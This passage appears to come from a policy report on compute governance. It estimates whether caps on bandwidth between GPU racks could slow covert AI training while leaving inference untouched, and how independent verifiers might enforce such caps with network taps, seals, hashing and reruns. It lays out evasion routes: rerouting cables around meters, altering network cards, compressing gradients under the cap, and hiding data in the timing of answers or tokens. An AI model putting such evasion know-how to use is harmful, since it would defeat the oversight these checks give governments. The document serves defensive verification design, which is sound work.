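The same pod needs far less bandwidth for inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the amount by assuming that each GPU processes at most about 10,000 tokens per second, with two bytes per token. A pod of 72 GPUs then moves 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes per second, or about 1.4 MB/s. Training needs roughly 93,000 times as much.

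Both figures are rough. Ten seconds is a round number for the length of a step, and a rack that finished each step in five seconds would need twice the bandwidth. But the gap between the figures is so wide that this imprecision hardly matters for ordinary training. Any cap between 2 MB/s and 1 GB/s would leave text inference unaffected and slow ordinary training more than a hundredfold. However, a developer facing a cap would have a strong reason to switch to another training method.

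### How Scher and Thiergart arrived at 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart made a similar calculation in 2024 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with pods of 128 H100s. The gradient was about 810 GB and a training step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod needed 131 GB/s in each direction. Text for inference needed 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less.

Scher and Thiergart then allowed for two ways to reduce training traffic. The first is to exchange updates less often, as in DiLoCo. Each pod trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 steps, works out how far its weights have moved, and then averages that change with the other pods. The second is to compress each update, for example by sending only the largest changes and rounding them heavily. They guessed that each method could cut traffic by a factor of 100 and that the savings would multiply. This lowered the required bandwidth 10,000-fold, from 131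 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s.

They wanted training to take about 100 times as long as it would on a normal network, so a 90-day run would take about 25 years. A hundredth of 13.1 MB/s is 131 KB/s, which they rounded to 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s. They present the figure as an illustration and say a real limit would need input from AI developers.

Their cap is only about one and a half times what the pod needs for text. With the newer figures for DeepSeek-R1, the same method yields no cap that both slows training a hundredfold and leaves enough bandwidth for inference. A 10,000-fold saving cuts the bandwidth the training run needs from 134 GB/s to 13.4 MB/s, so slowing it a hundredfold requires a cap of about 0.13 MB/s. A busy 72-GPU rack needs ten times that for text alone. A cap of 1.4 MB/s would let the rack work, but would slow the run only nine- or tenfold.

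Serving has become much faster since 2024, which explains most of the change. The older estimate implies about 310 tokens per second per GPU, and the newer one 10,000. Modern racks also train faster, so the assumed 10-second training step may be too long, and the true slowdown may be greater than tenfold. Scher and Thiergart think text could be compressed to less than one bit per token. At one bit, the busy rack would need only 90 KB/s, and a cap of 0.13 MB/s would again be enough, though it would leave no room for images.

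### An experiment with four GPUs

The only published measurements of such a cap's margins come from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server system, described earlier. They trained two small language models across the servers, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. They next ran inference for text, images and short videos, then trained the Llama model again using DiLoCo, with the servers exchanging updates every 500 steps.

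| Job | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Training with DiLoCo | Spikes of 150–200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s on average |

Generating video produced less traffic than generating images because each clip took so long to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a threshold of 1 MB/s, just above the peaks from image generation. DiLoCo cut total training traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its spikes still crossed the threshold and set off the alert.

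The system only raised alerts, so the claim that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop these runs is a projection. At that speed, transferring the ordinary run's 10 TB would take 116 days, and the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours. Without a cap, the ordinary run lasted about an hour and a half (10 TB at 2 GB/s), so DiLoCo training under the limit would take about twenty times as long. That is a serious penalty, but well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

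Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested inference under a light load. When they compared text with images, the servers handled one request every two seconds, which is close to idle for a commercial service. They estimate 1.4 MB/s for a busy 72-GPU rack, which is above their 1 MB/s limit.

The hardware also limits what a regulator can conclude from the results. The servers had no NVLink, so the two GPUs in each exchanged data about 20 times more slowly than they would in a typical training server of the same generation. The setup also used an ordinary Ethernet link instead of InfiniBand. The models fitted on one or two GPUs, whereas commercial services spread a model over dozens and combine several kinds of parallelism. The DiLoCo run exchanged data less often but apparently did not compress it, so it tested only one of the two savings in Scher and Thiergart's calculation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge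 most of these limits, and repeating the experiment on better hardware is first on their list of next steps.

### Why Lucid Computing allows 1 Gb/s

Lucid Computing bases its bandwidth limit on the most traffic a rack might need for inference. Its pod is one GB200 NVL72 rack serving a model with 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. At full load, the rack could read about 450,000 prompt tokens per second. At four bytes of text per token, that is 1.8 MB/s, and web formatting and encryption might triple it. Images take many more bytes per token, so a rack reading mostly images could need 30–60 MB/s. A cap of 125 MB/s, averaged over a minute, is at least twice that.

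Lucid Computing's cap is 125 times the limit from the four-GPU experiment, mostly because it covers a larger pod. Spread over 72 GPUs, it is about 1.7 MB/s per GPU. The experimental limit was 1 MB/s for a server with two GPUs, or 0.5 MB/s per GPU. The allowance for images and headroom easily explains the remaining factor of 3.5.

Lucid Computing can also set a looser cap because it relies on two further obstacles to training. The first is memory. Training takes several times as much memory as inference, because the GPUs have to store gradients and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. The company considers a developer who wants to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size of the one the pods serve. Training it would take about 480 TB of memory, while a rack has 13.5 TB of GPU memory, or 30.5 TB including the CPUs' memory. The developer would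 have to divide each copy of the model among at least 16 racks and pass intermediate results, called activations, from one rack to the next for every token.

The other obstacle is the random router described earlier. An activation is useful only to a rack that holds the next part of the model, and the router would send most activations to racks that don't hold it.

Lucid Computing combines these into a formula for the minimum slowdown:

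*I* ≥ *τ* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*)

- *I* is the number of GPU-hours the run needs under the design, divided by the number it would need on an unrestricted network.
- *τ* is how many tokens per second one pod could process in training with no cap.
- *S* is the number of stages, or parts, into which the developer divides the model.
- *b* is the number of bytes per token that cross from one stage to the next, after any compression.
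- *f* is the fraction of pods that can use a given delivery.
- *β* is the cap, in bytes per second.

The factor is 2(*S* − 1) because each token's activations cross each of the *S* − 1 boundaries between stages once going forward, and a gradient of the same size crosses back.

For the 60-trillion-weight model, *τ* is 12,000 tokens per second and *b* is about 32,800 bytes. With 16 stages, *f* is 1/16. Without a cap, each pod would carry 12,000 × 30 × 32,800 bytes, or about 11.8 GB/s. The cap of 125 MB/s is 94 times lower. Random routing multiplies the slowdown by another 16, for a total factor of about 1,500.

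If the developer compressed the activations fourfold, the slowdown would fall to about 370. Lucid Computing rounds this down to 350 as a conservative minimum. Its reference run takes about 10^27 operations, the same as the example run in the section on NVLink. At a slowdown of 370, that run would occupy 10,000 racks for four years.

### When the 350-fold floor gives way

The floor is an estimate for a system that nobody has built. It comes from the appendix that Claude generated, and Lucid Computing has a commercial interest in verification technology. The appendix identifies the assumptions that matter and gives lower figures for cases where they fail.

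| Assumptions about the 60-trillion-weight run | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Random routing works; no compression | 1,500 |
| Random routing works; fourfold compression | 370 |
| Random routing works; eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model | 140 |
| The operator controls which racks share a router; fourfold compression | 25 |

The last row is the most worrying because it requires only administrative changes, with no research breakthrough. If every rack behind a router holds the same part of the model, random delivery no longer matters. At a 25-fold slowdown, 10,000 racks could finish the reference run in a little over three months. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

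The compression figures may already be out of date. The appendix treats eightfold compression at frontier scale as unproven, but Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* 64-fold compression in training a model with 100 billion weights. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, used single A100 GPUs in five US data centres, with 16 GPUs holding each copy of the model, and trained it at about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data-centre system. In Lucid Computing's formula, 64-fold compression would reduce the slowdown from a factor of 1,500 to about 24, even with random routing still in place.

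Orion-100B is weak evidence that this would work for a finished frontier model. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, whereas a full run would need trillions, so nobody knows how good the model would have become. Each GPU also had its own connection of around 1 Gb/s, while Lucid Computing's cap would give each GPU about 14 Mb/s. Still, 350 is an estimate for known methods at modest compression, and a regulator shouldn't treat it as a guaranteed minimum.

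Scher and Thiergart also considered a model divided among 128 pods, under their much tighter cap of 125 KB/s. They found that even an unusually narrow model could process only 12.5 tokens per second. With hundredfold compression, training would still run about 2,000 times more slowly than Meta trained Llama 3.1 on a similar number of GPUs. A tight cap therefore works well against this kind of training even without a random router.

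### Models that fit in one pod

The memory obstacle that Lucid Computing describes does not apply to models small enough to fit in one rack. At the eight bytes per weight that Lucid's appendix assumes for training, a GB200 rack has enough GPU memory for a model of about 1.7 trillion weights. DeepSeek-R1 is smaller than that, so a developer could put a full copy in every rack, and the racks would only have to exchange updates.

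The company says models of this size are outside its claims, but it still expects the router and cap to stop several pods from training such a model efficiently. Its own formula makes that doubtful. Every pod needs the same averaged update, so a random delivery is rarely wasted and *f* is close to 1, which means nearly all of the restriction on training has to come from the cap.

The table applies the three proposed caps to DeepSeek-R1, starting from 134 GB/s. It assumes that the pods keep computing while they exchange updates and that the savings don't harm the model, both of which favour the developer.

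| How the pods exchange updates | 125 KB/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at every step | 1,100,000 times slower | 134,000 times | 1,100 times |
| 100 times less data | 11,000 times | 1,300 times | 11 times |
| 10,000 times less data | 107 times | 13 times | No slowdown |

For models that fit in one rack, the choice of cap matters a great deal, because a cap of 1 Gb/s stops ordinary training but does not stop a developer who achieves the full saving in bandwidth.

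### How much developers have saved so far

Scher and Thiergart based their assumed 10,000-fold saving on multiplying results from separate experiments on small models. A single large run has since come fairly close. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, a combined saving of about 4,400-fold. The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a normal data centre on nearly twice as much text.

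Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models used different data, so the comparison shows only that the method works at this size. Each participant downloaded the updates of all the others, so incoming traffic grew with the number of participants, which helps a regulator. Lucid Computing's appendix lists the largest public run of this kind at about 10 billion weights, but Covenant-72B has about seven times as many.

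Google has also been reducing the bandwidth that training needs, so that it can join distant data centres. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google DeepMind trained a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions with connections of 2–5 Gb/s. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s where ordinary training needed 198 Gb/s. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), finds no loss of quality relative to ordinary training in finished models of up to 9 billion weights. Google wanted training to survive hardware failures and to use spare chips in different places. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to keep reducing this traffic, whether or not a government caps it.

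None of these runs is near the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/2,000 of a run of 10^27. Larger runs of this kind have only been simulated. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled a developer who hides a run by spreading it over many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. With 100 Mb/s connections, the hardware for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $31 million, roughly three times as much as a single cluster, and the run could take up to two years.

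Rahman also varied the bandwidth, and those results are more useful for setting a cap.

| Bandwidth per site | Hardware cost for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | $13 million |
| 100 Mb/s | $31 million |
| 30 Mb/s | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s | $2.8 billion |

The cost rises about ninetyfold as bandwidth falls from 100 to 10 Mb/s. That range is just above the experimental limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) and well below Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s. Rahman nevertheless dismisses bandwidth caps because the hidden sites in the simulation would use ordinary internet connections that no regulator could restrict. That objection doesn't apply to a declared data centre where inspectors can check the cables.

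The simulated costs don't transfer directly to NVL72 pods. By Rahman's figures, a GB200 rack is about ten times as powerful as one of the small sites, so a developer would need fewer racks and lose less when averaging their updates. The model is also based on experiments with at most 16 groups of chips and 16 billion weights, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times more groups, so the general shape of the curve is more believable than any single cost estimate.

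### Inference that crosses racks

The other half of the premise is that inference needs little bandwidth between pods. That holds when one rack handles a request from start to finish, but many services now use the two-stage arrangement described earlier, in which the KV cache must travel from one group of GPUs to another. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Nvidia's Dynamo software and Moonshot AI's Mooncake among the systems that work this way.

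The cache is far larger than the text. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that a prompt of about 4,000 tokens produces a cache of 1.3 GB in Llama 3 70B and 0.27 GB in newer models such as Kimi K2. The prompt itself is about 8 KB. A busy rack handles many such prompts every second, but sending even the smaller cache for one of them would use the rack's whole allowance for two seconds under a 1 Gb/s cap, or four and a half minutes under a 1 MB/s cap.

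*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured the resulting traffic. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, a server with eight H200 GPUs produced between 2.6 and 60 Gb/s of cache data, depending on the model. The lower rates came from newer designs in which most layers store a small, fixed amount of data regardless of prompt length. All of these rates exceed 1 Gb/s, and an NVL72 has nine times as many GPUs as the server tested.

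Raising the cap to fit this traffic would also allow training. The Kimi K2 cache works out to about 66 KB per token. In Lucid Computing's example of a 60-trillion-weight model, a token's activations take up half that each time they pass between racks. A link fast enough to serve customers this way is therefore fast enough to train a model divided among racks.

Keeping both stages inside one rack, where NVLink can carry the cache, looks more practical. Some operators would lose efficiency. In the case study from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua, sending long prompts to a separate cluster raised throughput by 54 per cent over a conventional arrangement, but by only about 15 per cent at equal cost. Giving up 15 per cent would be tolerable for the sake of an international agreement, although the figure comes from a single company's tests with one model. Models too large for one rack would be a bigger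 problem, since the regulator would have to permit larger pods, perhaps using the larger NVLink domains on Nvidia's roadmap.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use it after the initial training, called pre-training, to improve skills such as programming and mathematics. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing power. It sends text out of the pod, just as serving a model to customers does.

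The generating pods don't need to exchange gradients. They only need fresh weights from time to time, sent one way. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1 is 671 GB, so loading it into a pod would take about an hour and a half at 1 Gb/s, eight days at 1 MB/s and two months at 1 Mb/s. An eight-day delay would seriously hamper reinforcement learning and a two-month delay would probably end it, but an operator couldn't run a normal inference service with either delay. Most proposals therefore include an exception for loading models, which weakens the restriction on reinforcement learning.

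Sarbakysh and Moskvin say bandwidth caps may fail for reinforcement learning, which they didn't test. Reinforcement learning could account for a large share of future training. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the computing power in a very large run to go into generating synthetic data and reinforcement-learning attempts, which are easier to divide among sites than pre-training.

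A regulator could monitor the weights that operators load instead of the bandwidth. An operator who serves a finished model loads the same weights repeatedly, while reinforcement learning requires new ones every few hours or days. If all weights had to pass through a server that the verifier trusts, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for model loading, the verifier would notice frequent changes. The regulator could then limit how many different versions each pod may load in a month. This would be a separate rule that needs its own equipment, and the bandwidth cap would only make it harder to bring in weights by another route.

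### Fine-tuning and training inside one pod

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model with a small amount of further training. A common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. If there were a thousandth as many additional weights as DeepSeek-R1 has, the gradient would be 1.3 GB instead of 1.3 TB. At one step every 10 seconds, and with no attempt to reduce the traffic, each pod would need about 134 MB/s, almost exactly Lucid Computing's cap. The 1 MB/s limit would slow the same job more than a hundredfold.

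A developer may be able to carry out prohibited training within a single pod. The draft treaty discussed earlier would prohibit pre-training above 10^24 operations and fine-tuning above 10^23, according to Rahman. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes, a single GB200 rack would reach 10^23 operations in four days and 10^24 in 40, with no traffic to any other rack. A bandwidth cap can't enforce thresholds that low unless the pods are much smaller than an NVL72, and smaller pods would make it harder to serve large models. Lucid Computing accepts this limitation and leaves single-pod training to a later phase, in which a verifier would rerun samples of the work.

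### Choosing a number

The evidence favours separate limits for inbound and outbound traffic. Lucid Computing proposes 125 MB/s in each direction to leave room for incoming images, but it estimates that a rack answering in text sends out only 1–2 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart also suggest setting the limit in each direction to suit the pod's declared workload.

A regulator could keep the incoming limit at 125 MB/s and reduce the outgoing limit to 2 MB/s, or 16 Mb/s. Text services on an NVL72 would continue as before. A run that trained DeepSeek-R1 with a 10,000-fold reduction in communication would need to send 13.4 MB/s from each pod. The symmetrical cap would not slow that run, but the lower outgoing limit would make it take nearly seven times as long. With the reduction that Covenant-72B achieved, it would take about 15 times as long. Racks that generate images or return other large outputs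 would need a higher limit, so the regulator could reserve some pods for that work and inspect them more often.

A slowdown of seven to 15 times is far below the hundredfold target, but it would stretch a 90-day run to between 21 months and nearly four years, giving inspectors and whistleblowers much more time to discover the run. The regulator would have to repeat the calculation whenever developers published a better way to compress updates, and a tenfold improvement in compression would remove most or all of the delay.

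## Checking independently that the rule is kept

Most of the monitoring described so far runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator could falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a procedure for their bandwidth limit in which the operator must vouch that the monitoring program covers every link between machines and that nobody has altered its readings. An operator hiding a training run would only need to make one of those claims false, for example by leaving a cable out of the program's configuration, so a verifier who doesn't trust the operator needs other evidence.

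Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival states might collect it. Adapted to a limit on traffic between pods, the procedure could run in this order:

1. Inspectors count the accelerators, trace the cables and compare both with the operator's declaration.
2. They seal the equipment that enforces the limit and install cameras around it.
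3. The GPUs, network cards and switches attest to their firmware and settings.
4. Equipment outside the operator's control measures traffic on the links that matter.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the recorded traffic at random, and the operator has to show which declared job produced it.

The order matters because even a perfectly accurate meter is no help if an unrecorded cable runs around it.

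### Inspections and seals

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, since this needs access but no new technology. Anyone walking through the hall with a floor plan should notice an undeclared rack. GPUs in another building are harder to find, so Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres.

A large cluster has too many cables and cards for inspectors to examine them all, so they would have to sample. If a share *p* of the items have a problem and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching a problem that affects 1 per cent of items, however large the cluster is.

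If an attacker built the kind of bridge described earlier by altering one SuperNIC in each rack of the 100-rack example cluster, 0.7 per cent of the cluster's SuperNICs would be altered. Inspectors who examined 300 cards would have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one altered card, though they would still have to recognise the alteration. If the operator had instead rerouted just one of the 14,400 cables between GPUs and switches, inspectors who checked 300 cables would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore detect widespread tampering, but the few places where someone could join whole pods together need a full inspection and a camera.

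Seals help between inspection visits. Petrie and Aarne distinguish enclosures that show evidence of tampering from enclosures that disable the chip when opened. Tamper-evident enclosures are enough to check what an operator has already done, but a guarantee about future use requires enclosures that disable the chip.

A state could practise defeating seals on copies in its own laboratories, so Cankaya would also continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cabling of the verifier's equipment, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would check devices at random. This would be expensive and intrusive, and the cost estimates below leave it out.

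### How a network tap works

A network tap copies the traffic on a link so that someone can examine it elsewhere. The most detailed assessment of taps is an April 2026 research note by nacicankaya.

A passive tap on optical fibre can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, which divert perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the light to a recorder. It adds no delay and has no electronics that could alter the data, but it weakens the signal, and fast links have little signal to spare. Single-mode fibre, the usual choice for longer links, can normally tolerate the loss, but multimode fibre, a cheaper type for short distances, often can't. Even a small loss would make some links in a large cluster fail more often, and a brief failure can interrupt a training job.

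An active tap receives the data and transmits it again. This adds a delay, but lets the tap remove hidden messages, such as those encoded in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. The research note recommends active taps at the connection to the outside world, where users wouldn't notice a delay of a few milliseconds, and passive taps inside the cluster.

Neither kind has to reveal the contents to the verifier. The tap can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later challenges a hash, the operator has to produce data that matches it, and in practice can't make up other data that would match.

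Under this scheme, a verifier could guess a likely message, hash it and look for a match, so the tap has to divide the stream in a way that makes guessing impractical. The operator also has to reproduce the data exactly, but companies rarely keep packet headers, so either the tap should hash only the packets' contents or the operator should start storing the headers too.

### Which links to tap, and what it costs

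The percentages in the table are the research note's estimates of the cost of parts, as a share of the whole facility's cost.

| Link | What the traffic contains | How much to record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre to the outside | Prompts, answers, administrators' commands | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| GPUs to storage | Datasets, models, checkpoints | Hashes of everything | About 0.3–0.5% |
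| Optical links between accelerators | Gradients, KV caches | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | Partial results from each layer | Samples, using modified parts | No estimate |

The outside connection is cheap to tap because serving a language model produces so little traffic. The research note considers 256 H100-class GPUs in 32 servers, running at the speeds that DeepSeek has published for its own service. Six servers process prompts, and the other 26 generate answers at 14,800 tokens per second each:

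- 26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens per second
- 385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s, or 0.77 Gb/s

Most of the 250 bytes are labels and formatting, because a typical service sends each token in a separate message. Incoming prompts add less than 2 MB/s. An ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could therefore monitor all 256 GPUs.

The packaging also matters for the limits in the previous section. At the same rate, a pod of 72 GPUs would send out about 27 MB/s, well above an outgoing limit of 2 MB/s. To stay within that limit, an operator would have to send bare tokens out of the pod and add the formatting afterwards.

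For 200,000 GPUs, the estimated traffic totals about 600 Gb/s. Real traffic could be much higher, so the research note's budget allows for 100 times as much. That would take about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, so the parts would cost about 0.01 per cent as much as the facility.

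The parts for the storage links cost roughly $35,000–60,000 for each group of 256 GPUs, or 0.3–0.5 per cent of the group's cost of about $12 million. One line in the note's appendix gives 0.6–0.75 per cent instead, which would fit a cluster whose operator also had to buy compatible transceivers for nearly $40,000 more.

The links between accelerators carry far too much data to record in full, up to about 205 Tb/s for one such group. The proposed solution is to put a passive splitter on every fibre and use an optical switch to connect one fibre at a time to a recorder, chosen at random so that the operator can't predict which link will be sampled next. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2 per cent. Costs approach the top of the range where the operator has to replace transceivers. Supply is a bigger obstacle than price. Covering 100 million H100-equivalents,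 the stock that Epoch AI expects by 2027, would take about 390,000 of these switches, but manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023.

These estimates are for Hopper clusters, and newer links will be harder to tap. At 1.6 Tb/s, the light that a splitter diverts would probably need to be amplified before a recorder could read it.

For a limit on training, the best place for a network tap is probably the edge of each pod, since gradients passing between racks never reach the data centre's outside connection. If a pod is already capped at 1 Gb/s, its traffic is small enough to record. A cheap device could hash everything that crosses the boundary, and the operator would have to store at most about 11 TB per day in each direction. The recordings could expose an operator who used the allowance for compressed gradients instead of answers, which the cap alone would not reveal.

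### Why the copper links are harder

Inside an NVL72, GPUs exchange data as electrical signals over copper, and a passive device can't split these signals the way it can split light. The signal may arrive with as little as one part in 30,000 of its original power, so a receiver needs elaborate processing to recover the bits. A tap would have to do the same processing and then send on a new signal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls taps at this level "very difficult" and considers taps between servers or racks more practical, even though they capture less.

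The research note describes two ways to tap copper links, and both need a manufacturer's help. One is for Nvidia to add circuits to its NVLink switch chip, where the data is already digital, to copy samples to a monitoring port. The circuits would take up little space and wouldn't slow the traffic, but only Nvidia can modify the chip.

The alternative is a retimer, a chip that cleans up a weakened signal and sends it on. Gazettabyte's *Adtran breaks the 1W barrier with 800G linear pluggable optics* describes Blue Heron, a 3.2 Tb/s retimer from the chip company Credo that could extend copper links between accelerators. Standard retimers have no output for the data they recover, so Credo or a competitor would have to add one. Each retimer would also delay the signal by 60 nanoseconds or more. Carrying a GB200 rack's 130 TB/s of NVLink traffic would take more than 300 chips of Blue Heron's capacity.

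Either approach would need at least a year before manufacturing could begin, and a tap would record only scrambled data if the rack encrypts NVLink. The verifier can check a limit on traffic between pods without copper taps, because the rule allows any traffic inside a pod. The taps would matter for a rule against training within one pod. Without them, the verifier would have to look for datasets and checkpoints on the storage links, and for unexplained answers at the pod's edge.

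### Whether Nvidia's DPUs could be the inspectors

Nvidia's DPUs seem convenient for inspecting traffic, since many clusters already have them and they run separately from the host computer. In 2026 Amodo Design tested whether a BlueField-3 could hash traffic at its full network speed of 400 Gb/s.

The card's encryption circuits reached only about 162 Gb/s, whatever the packet size, because each packet had to travel from the card's memory to the circuits and back. Nvidia advertises 400 Gb/s for encrypting traffic as it passes through, but in that mode the card gives software only the pass-or-fail result of each packet's check, not the fingerprint. The card's general-purpose processors were also too slow.

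A server with a 32-core AMD processor did better. It kept up with nearly 400 Gb/s of incoming traffic when packets were 1,500 bytes, a normal size for Ethernet, or larger, but fell behind at 512 bytes and below. This is encouraging because AI clusters mostly use large packets for bulk transfers. However, a server for every link would take up far too much space, since the example cluster would need 14,400 of them, eight for each compute tray. Its links also run at 800 Gb/s, twice as fast as the one in the test. Amodo Design concludes that large systems will probably need FPGAs or custom chips.

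The results show that BlueField-3 is too slow to hash everything that GPUs exchange at full speed. It should still be fast enough for a capped link or for the 0.77 Gb/s that 256 GPUs send to users. Amodo Design thinks a DPU with 32 to 64 cores might manage 400 Gb/s, but hasn't tested BlueField-4. Even a fast enough DPU couldn't hash the GPU traffic between Vera Rubin racks, because that traffic bypasses it, but it could report the SuperNICs' counters.

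Speed is only part of the problem, because the operator normally administers the DPU. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that workshop participants found programmable network cards easier to experiment with but FPGAs more secure. A DPU would suit an early demonstration, or a cloud company checking its tenants.

### Monitors that neither side has to trust

A US regulator inspecting a US company might accept a monitor made by Nvidia, even though Nvidia has an interest in pleasing its customers, but a rival state almost certainly would not. China has already accused Nvidia of building in backdoors, and the US government would have similar doubts about Chinese monitors.

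Inspecting the chips wouldn't prove that they can be trusted. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that adversaries can agree to physical inspections but probably not to a shared chip.

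The proposed alternative is to let each side use its own device and observe the other's. In the design from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, it works like this:

1. The verifier's device hashes the traffic and sends the hashes out over an optical fibre.
2. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of that output. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own data, so it would notice if the device sent anything else.
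3. The operator's device retransmits the hashes on a fixed schedule, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself.
4. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that the operator hasn't changed anything.

Both sides then need to trust only the splitters and other simple optical parts, which inspectors can examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory without warning. A country that trusts Nvidia could use an Nvidia monitor as its own device, and the other side would only have to check its output.

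This arrangement limits the choice of hashing method, which makes Amodo Design's results less encouraging. The methods that kept up with 1,500-byte packets, SipHash and AES-GMAC, are secure only while their key stays secret. The operator would need the key to recompute the hashes, and might then be able to forge a match. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. FPGAs running SHA-3, which also needs no key, look more suitable, and the research note estimates that one mid-range FPGA could handle 400 Gb/s.

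Nobody has built the complete device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months. Ulyssean and Amodo Design have each built prototype network taps, but a tap that copies traffic is much simpler than one that two hostile governments can both accept.

### Comparing the recordings with declared work

When the verifier challenges a hash, the operator loads the original data onto an isolated group of computers inside the data centre. Cankaya would include separate machines that the operator, the verifier and a third party each trust. The machines rerun the declared job, compare their results and send out only a brief verdict. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

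An exact rerun is possible only if the operator records how it did the work. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. For inference, the operator would have to log the model's weights, the type of GPU, the software versions, how it divided the model among GPUs, and how many requests it processed together. For permitted training, the verifier could rerun a short stretch from a saved checkpoint and compare the resulting gradients with a sample of the recorded ones.

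If the operator can't produce data that matches the hash, it fails the check. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be an undeclared job, a mistake in the log or a faulty chip. A cheating operator could blame every mismatch on equipment, but treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would therefore have to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on what the operator must disclose to an investigation when errors exceed it. Cankaya leaves the details of that investigation open, partly because they are political.

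An operator could also hide messages in a model's answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that each token could conceal about 0.1 bits if reruns have to tolerate small rounding differences. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. The same method would be of little use for training across capped pods, because a pod of 72 GPUs could hide only about 14 kb/s. That is roughly 1/7,000 of what it would need to train DeepSeek-R1 at full speed, even with the 10,000-fold reduction in traffic assumed earlier.

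## How much Nvidia's control of the whole system helps

Many of the controls described so far need new firmware that only Nvidia can sign. In a cluster built entirely from its products, Nvidia designs the GPU, the NVLink switch, the SuperNIC, the DPU, the scale-out switch and most of the management software, and it could make each one reject any device that fails a check. In a mixed cluster, several companies, some of them competitors, would first have to agree on which checks a device must pass and who certifies it. The controls would therefore be easier to introduce in an all-Nvidia cluster, but the largest buyers tend to mix suppliers.

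### A chain of checks from GPU to cluster

Suppose a regulator licenses a cluster of Vera Rubin racks with a limit on traffic between pods. If all the equipment is Nvidia's, the devices could enforce the limit as a chain, each checking its neighbour before exchanging data with it.

| Step | Check | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU starts | It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed | Yes |
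| GPU identifies itself | It signs a report of its identity and firmware | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, if the operator uses it |
| GPU joins NVLink | The controller demands that report before setting up routes | No; the controller goes by slot or serial number |
| Data leaves the tray | The SuperNIC sends only what a regulator's signed policy allows | In part; Astra can set the policy, but the cloud provider writes it |
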